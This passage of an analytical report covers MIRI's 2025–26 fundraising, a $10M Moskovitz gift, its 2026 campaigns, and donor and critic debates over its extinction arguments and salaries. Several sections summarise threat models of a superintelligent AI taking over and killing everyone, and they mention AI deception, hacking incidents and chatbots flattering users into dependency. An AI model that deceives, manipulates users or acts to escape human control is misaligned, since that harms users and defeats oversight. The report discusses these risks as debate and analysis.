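Moskovitz's money had reached MIRI before. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Good Ventures, which paid for most of the 2020 grant. But in 2024 he seemed to be moving away from the circles MIRI belongs to. Open Philanthropy announced on the EA Forum that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and apologised to the groups affected.

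In comments on the forum, Moskovitz criticised the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. He objected to their habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea apart from its associations and the people who hold it. He thought this allowed things he did not want to support. He wrote that he could not choose the EA community's norms but could control "whether I fuel it". He was tired of learning that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

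Moskovitz's comments conflict less than they seem to with the $10M for MIRI, an institute co-founded by the best-known rationalist. He was complaining about a community's norms and the company it kept, and he did not mention MIRI's work. Good Ventures had also said that it did not plan to leave any of its main fields. In October 2025 it said it was open to funding some of the work it had dropped or avoided, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, but that update did not concern MIRI.

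Neither MIRI's announcement nor anything Moskovitz has said about AI since then explains the gift. His clearest recent statement appeared in a *New York Times* article about Anthropic's stock market debut, which Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake, worth billions of dollars by the debut, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. He told the newspaper that they had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its rivals should now "slow down and stop racing". This is closer to MIRI's position than one might expect from an early investor in Anthropic, but a slowdown is much less than the international halt MIRI wants. He also said this months after he gave MIRI the money.

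### What MIRI did in 2026

MIRI told supporters that the gifts let it be "much more confident" about hiring and ambitious plans. The rapid growth of its communications team is consistent with this. By September the team's writers and analysts had launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. MIRI called the channel an experiment, and it matches the goal MIRI gave in the appeal of responding faster to events. MIRI also gave away 1,000 e-book copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

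Some of MIRI's policy writing also became more immediate. It published a memo on an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help, and noted that the field is used in cryptography and medical imaging. Another memo collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that suggest a willingness to coordinate on AI. This matters because the draft agreement cannot work without China. However, official statements are easy to make, and a government can express interest in global governance for years without accepting inspectors in its data centres.

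In November 2026, MIRI began its largest public effort since the book, an advertising campaign made with the agency Don't Panic. Its premise was that the public never agreed to the risks of superintelligence. MIRI planned to show a video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign was a large departure from the 2024 strategy, which focused on policymakers.

The campaign soon drew criticism on LessWrong. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the user rcc welcomed the investment but doubted that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject. rcc wrote that it made viewers feel that human extinction would be bad, which they already believed, but did not define superintelligence or explain why it might cause extinction. Viewers had to visit a website to find the argument. Another user thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have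 heard that AI might kill everyone.

Both could be right about different viewers. A short advertisement may move people who are already uneasy but have no effect on those who find the idea absurd. MIRI could find out by surveying people before and after they see it.

MIRI's leaders also changed how they described their position in the autumn. In a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, Aaron Scher wrote that MIRI had warned of extinction for more than two decades and that people in the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger. In another update, MIRI cited calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. These calls went further than the statement that company heads had signed in 2023.

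MIRI's updates in early November 2026 did not mention a new fundraiser, and no news of one had appeared by the start of December. MIRI needed one less than it had a year earlier. If it spent between $8M and $10M in 2026 and received nothing more, it would finish the year with $16M to $18M, enough for two years at the median budget in its 2025 appeal.

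## What did donors and critics say about the appeal?

Most of the public discussion was on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Far fewer people commented there than gave money, and hardly any donors explained their decision. The comments give a good picture of well-informed readers' objections, but little indication of how many donors shared them.

### A record of successes and failures

One EA Forum commenter wanted a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the past several years. The commenter believed that MIRI kept most of its work private for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. They thought this might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but it seemed to them a poor way to raise money from the public. They said MIRI could disclose a project's cost, the hours spent on it and whether it was still running, even if the project was too dangerous to describe. A reader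 of MIRI's 2024 post had made a similar complaint.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that secrecy was not the main reason. He said MIRI wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one at length. It was looking for donors who would fund a mix of experiments and accept that most would fail. Sabien thought donors who wanted a specific, known product should give less. He acknowledged that most EA Forum readers want to measure what their money achieves, and said MIRI posted there for the few who felt differently and because the communities share a history.

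The commenter pointed out that other groups change their plans often and still answer donors' questions. The commenter asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time.

In Sabien's personal opinion, Agent Foundations was a success because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, and the book was another success. He thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He added that projects need someone with a clear vision in charge, that small, clear projects succeed more often, and that MIRI's estimates of its own chances tend to be about right.

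This told donors more about MIRI's failures than the appeal had, but it mostly didn't explain how MIRI knew. Influence on other researchers is a fair test of Agent Foundations as scholarship, though MIRI's aim was to solve alignment. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact. MIRI spent about $14.5M in 2020 and 2021, and donors still can't tell how much went to the failed push. The claim about accurate estimates should be the easiest to support, since MIRI could publish some old estimates beside the results without revealing anything dangerous.

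The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, makes a better case for the freedom Sabien wanted. He argues that organisations do worse work when they must constantly justify themselves, and that donors should reward exceptional past work with more latitude. This makes sense for donors who already trust MIRI's judgement, which other critics on the forum did not.

### Did deep learning change the argument?

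Yarrow Bouchard, the most persistent of these critics, argued that the appeal deserved close scrutiny because the $6M to $10M MIRI wanted could otherwise go to the world's poorest people, animals in factory farms or other AI safety groups. MIRI also wanted to influence international policy, and Bouchard wrote that Yudkowsky had acknowledged his preferred policy might make wars more likely. Bouchard's main evidence against MIRI's judgement came from Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

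Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, argues in *More Was Possible* that most of the book repeats a case Yudkowsky had developed by 2008. In that scenario, an AI improves itself until it far exceeds humanity, ends up with goals nobody intended, and kills everyone while pursuing them. At the time, Yudkowsky imagined that programmers would write AI by hand, and he doubted the potential of deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produced today's systems. The book argues that developers "grow" these networks without understanding them, so we should expect alien goals. Collier objects that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion from the opposite assumption.

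She expects MIRI to reply that the danger doesn't depend on how people build AI, but asks why, in that case, the book spends so much time on current methods. She also thinks some facts about current systems count against MIRI. Developers train them on human writing, and when chatbots flatter users into dependency, it is easy to see why, because flattery keeps people using the product.

Collier thinks these details also matter for policy. In her view, MIRI's case for strict chip controls assumes a sudden jump in AI ability that leaves one chance to get alignment right. If progress is gradual, researchers may be able to learn from failures in weaker systems.

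Sabien replied on the forum that the choice between deep learning and older methods had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's argument, because any system powerful enough to end wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, however people built it. He compared this to playing chess against a strong program, where a person can't predict the moves but can confidently predict who will win. He thought deep learning made the problem worse because developers understood their systems even less than they would ones they had built by hand.

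Another commenter accused Sabien of defending a weaker claim than the one in the book. The commenter thought it reasonable to say that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, but MIRI says it will almost certainly kill everyone. An AI might strike a deal with people, or have no goals of its own and remain a tool, and the commenter thought MIRI could rule out such cases only with a detailed account of how real AI works. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims and said that some of MIRI's predictions, such as deception and hacking by AI systems, were already coming true. The incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 support him on that point, but they are much better evidence that AI is hard to control than that extinction is nearly certain.

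Max Harms, who works at MIRI and says he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, gave a fuller reply in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He argues that the case for danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. The book's story of an AI takeover deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much until it has already won. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, however much they know about spacecraft, because failure would kill everyone.

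In the comments on Harms's essay, Collier conceded that she had overstated MIRI's view of self-improvement. She still thought the book's argument depended on a sharp break between earlier AI and the first dangerous AI. The book set out to show that every current plan must fail, but she thought it showed at most that they might. For example, she doubted that intelligence alone would let an AI design biological weapons without long rounds of laboratory experiments. But she said she would agree with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

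That concession matters more to a donor than the rest of the exchange, because people can want a halt without believing extinction is nearly certain. Michael Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, puts the risk at roughly 50% and still wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. He says nobody has yet made a good case for a pause to people with his level of confidence. By claiming near-certainty, MIRI may therefore lose the support of people who would back its policy but are less sure of extinction.

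Part of Bouchard's attack proved unreliable. Bouchard had claimed that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI, which relies on rules written by programmers, around 2015 or 2016 and never explained why he changed his mind. Another user produced a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that the usual systems of that type would never yield general intelligence. In January 2026, after looking up the old Facebook conversations behind the claim, Bouchard added a correction asking readers to treat the earlier account as unreliable memory. Collier's criticism doesn't depend on that account, because she says only that Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted the mistake.

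If MIRI's argument applies to any method of building AI, as Sabien's defence implies, then the success of deep learning can't count as evidence for its basic claim. Sceptical donors would want to know what discovery about AI would make MIRI less worried, but Sabien did not name one.

### Pay

In January and February 2026, EA Forum users argued about salaries at MIRI. The argument began under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay in which Matthew Barnett and others at Mechanize, a startup working to speed up AI, criticised the book. One user suspected that money had influenced the essay. Bouchard replied that people could say the same of MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000 and would probably lose its donors if the two declared the risk low. Bouchard did not believe money explained their views and wanted to show how easy such accusations are to make.

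Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought these salaries were modest for the AI industry. He said researchers on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, start at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably receive about $500,000 more in equity. Yudkowsky wrote that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. Even Barnett, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about the danger and stands to profit if his company succeeds, called the charge of bias very weak. He guessed that Yudkowsky could earn as much in work unrelated to AI risk.

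The salaries are a bigger problem for MIRI's reputation. One user worried that $600,000 would seem like a lot of money to people who might otherwise support AI safety, regardless of what OpenAI pays. The two salaries together equal about a tenth of MIRI's median budget for 2026.

An anonymous critic on a small forum that mocks the rationalists wrote that executive pay at MIRI had risen from $1.3M to $3.1M in 2024, and asked why it took so much money to write a book and appear on podcasts. Charities usually report executive pay as a total for all officers, directors and key employees, so it can rise because more people qualify as well as because someone gets a raise. MIRI's appeal didn't list individual salaries, so donors had to look them up in its tax filings.

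### Was MIRI asking loudly enough?

Some supporters worried instead that MIRI was not pushing hard enough for money. With about a week left in the campaign, Alexander Mueller wrote on LessWrong that the fundraiser's counter showed $547,024. Half of that was matching money, so only about $273,000 had come from donors. At that pace they would give $368,000 by the deadline, and MIRI would lose about $1.2M of the match. Mueller asked why MIRI wasn't trying harder on other platforms, donated about $1,000 and posted the appeal on Twitter. Another user also found the lack of promotion odd and guessed that MIRI might have funders ready to step in if the campaign failed.

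Donors gave almost five times what Mueller projected. The projection was too low partly because it assumed a steady pace, although the campaign ended on the last day of the tax year. The counter was probably also out of date, since MIRI's final accounts show almost twice as much raised before 25 December as the counter did. The guess about funders in reserve looks wrong too, because MIRI says the donor who offered $2.9M got in touch only in January.

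The complaint about promotion is harder to dismiss because MIRI has not published how its new donors heard about the campaign. Without that information, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether more publicity would have brought in many more.

### How independent givers ranked MIRI

Dickens and Mowshowitz published their recommendations in November, before MIRI opened the campaign, so they were judging the organisation without having seen its appeal. Both rated MIRI highly, but neither ranked it first.

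Dickens included MIRI among his top contenders. The book's launch had gone better than he expected, at around the 75th percentile of his predictions. He preferred MIRI's policy research to that of any other group because it starts from what would prevent extinction and works back to the policies needed. He thought most groups start by looking for something new to publish. MIRI's warnings seem to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which might be MIRI's most harmful effect, but Dickens forgave this because he thought MIRI could not have predicted it.

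He also gave MIRI what he called a "stable preference bonus". MIRI had been his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024, so he expected to keep liking it. He has grown wary of AI safety groups that seem to put extinction risk first and then do something else, and he trusts those that make their priority plain. Collier takes much the same steadiness as a sign that the authors can't update their beliefs. Both readings are possible because MIRI has changed its methods several times while keeping its basic view of the danger. Its steadiness is a good reason to trust it to spend money on the cause it describes, but doesn't show that it is right about the cause.

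Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns to Congress. He chose it largely because it was small, had no support from grantmakers and did work he thought nobody else was covering. MIRI could not compete on those grounds because it had $10M in reserves and a large grant from SFF. In 2024, it had also ruled out organising protests.

Mowshowitz gave MIRI his highest rating for confidence, meaning he knew enough to be sure it was at least a good choice. He also rated it as able to make good use of more than $2M. He gave many other groups the same two ratings, and his top choice was Lightcone. He disclosed that he sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation. He called MIRI's book "at least a modest success on its own terms" and thought MIRI should have money to pursue its own strategy even where he disagreed, but he told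 readers to donate only if its approach fitted their view of the world.

Mowshowitz's praise is not fully independent of MIRI's other funding, because he has been a recommender for SFF three times, including on the track behind most of MIRI's 2025 grant. A donor who saw the guide and the SFF match as separate endorsements would have been counting some of the same judgement twice. Mowshowitz warned that SFF recommenders have too little time to investigate every promising applicant and must rely on rules of thumb.

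### The people who pay for warnings about AI

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a broader attack on the money behind AI safety a few weeks before the appeal. Fortune (2025) reported that he had called public distrust of AI manufactured and cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium. She argues that much of their money comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism, and puts the total at more than $1 billion. She names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

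Sacks was attacking a whole field, and MIRI can account for only a small part of that sum, since it received about $41M in contributions from all sources between 2019 and 2024. But the description of the donors fits MIRI well. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin have all paid for its work, and Moskovitz's $10M came only months after Sacks's post. The critic who had questioned MIRI's executive pay similarly wrote during the December campaign that MIRI depended on a few rich donors and could not survive in its present form on gifts from ordinary rationalists.

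The final figures support that, since the $1.8M from the December donors would cover less than three months of MIRI's median budget. But they don't support Sacks's larger claim. Rich donors can pay to spread a warning, but that doesn't explain why Hinton, Bengio and current employees of the AI companies have given similar warnings.
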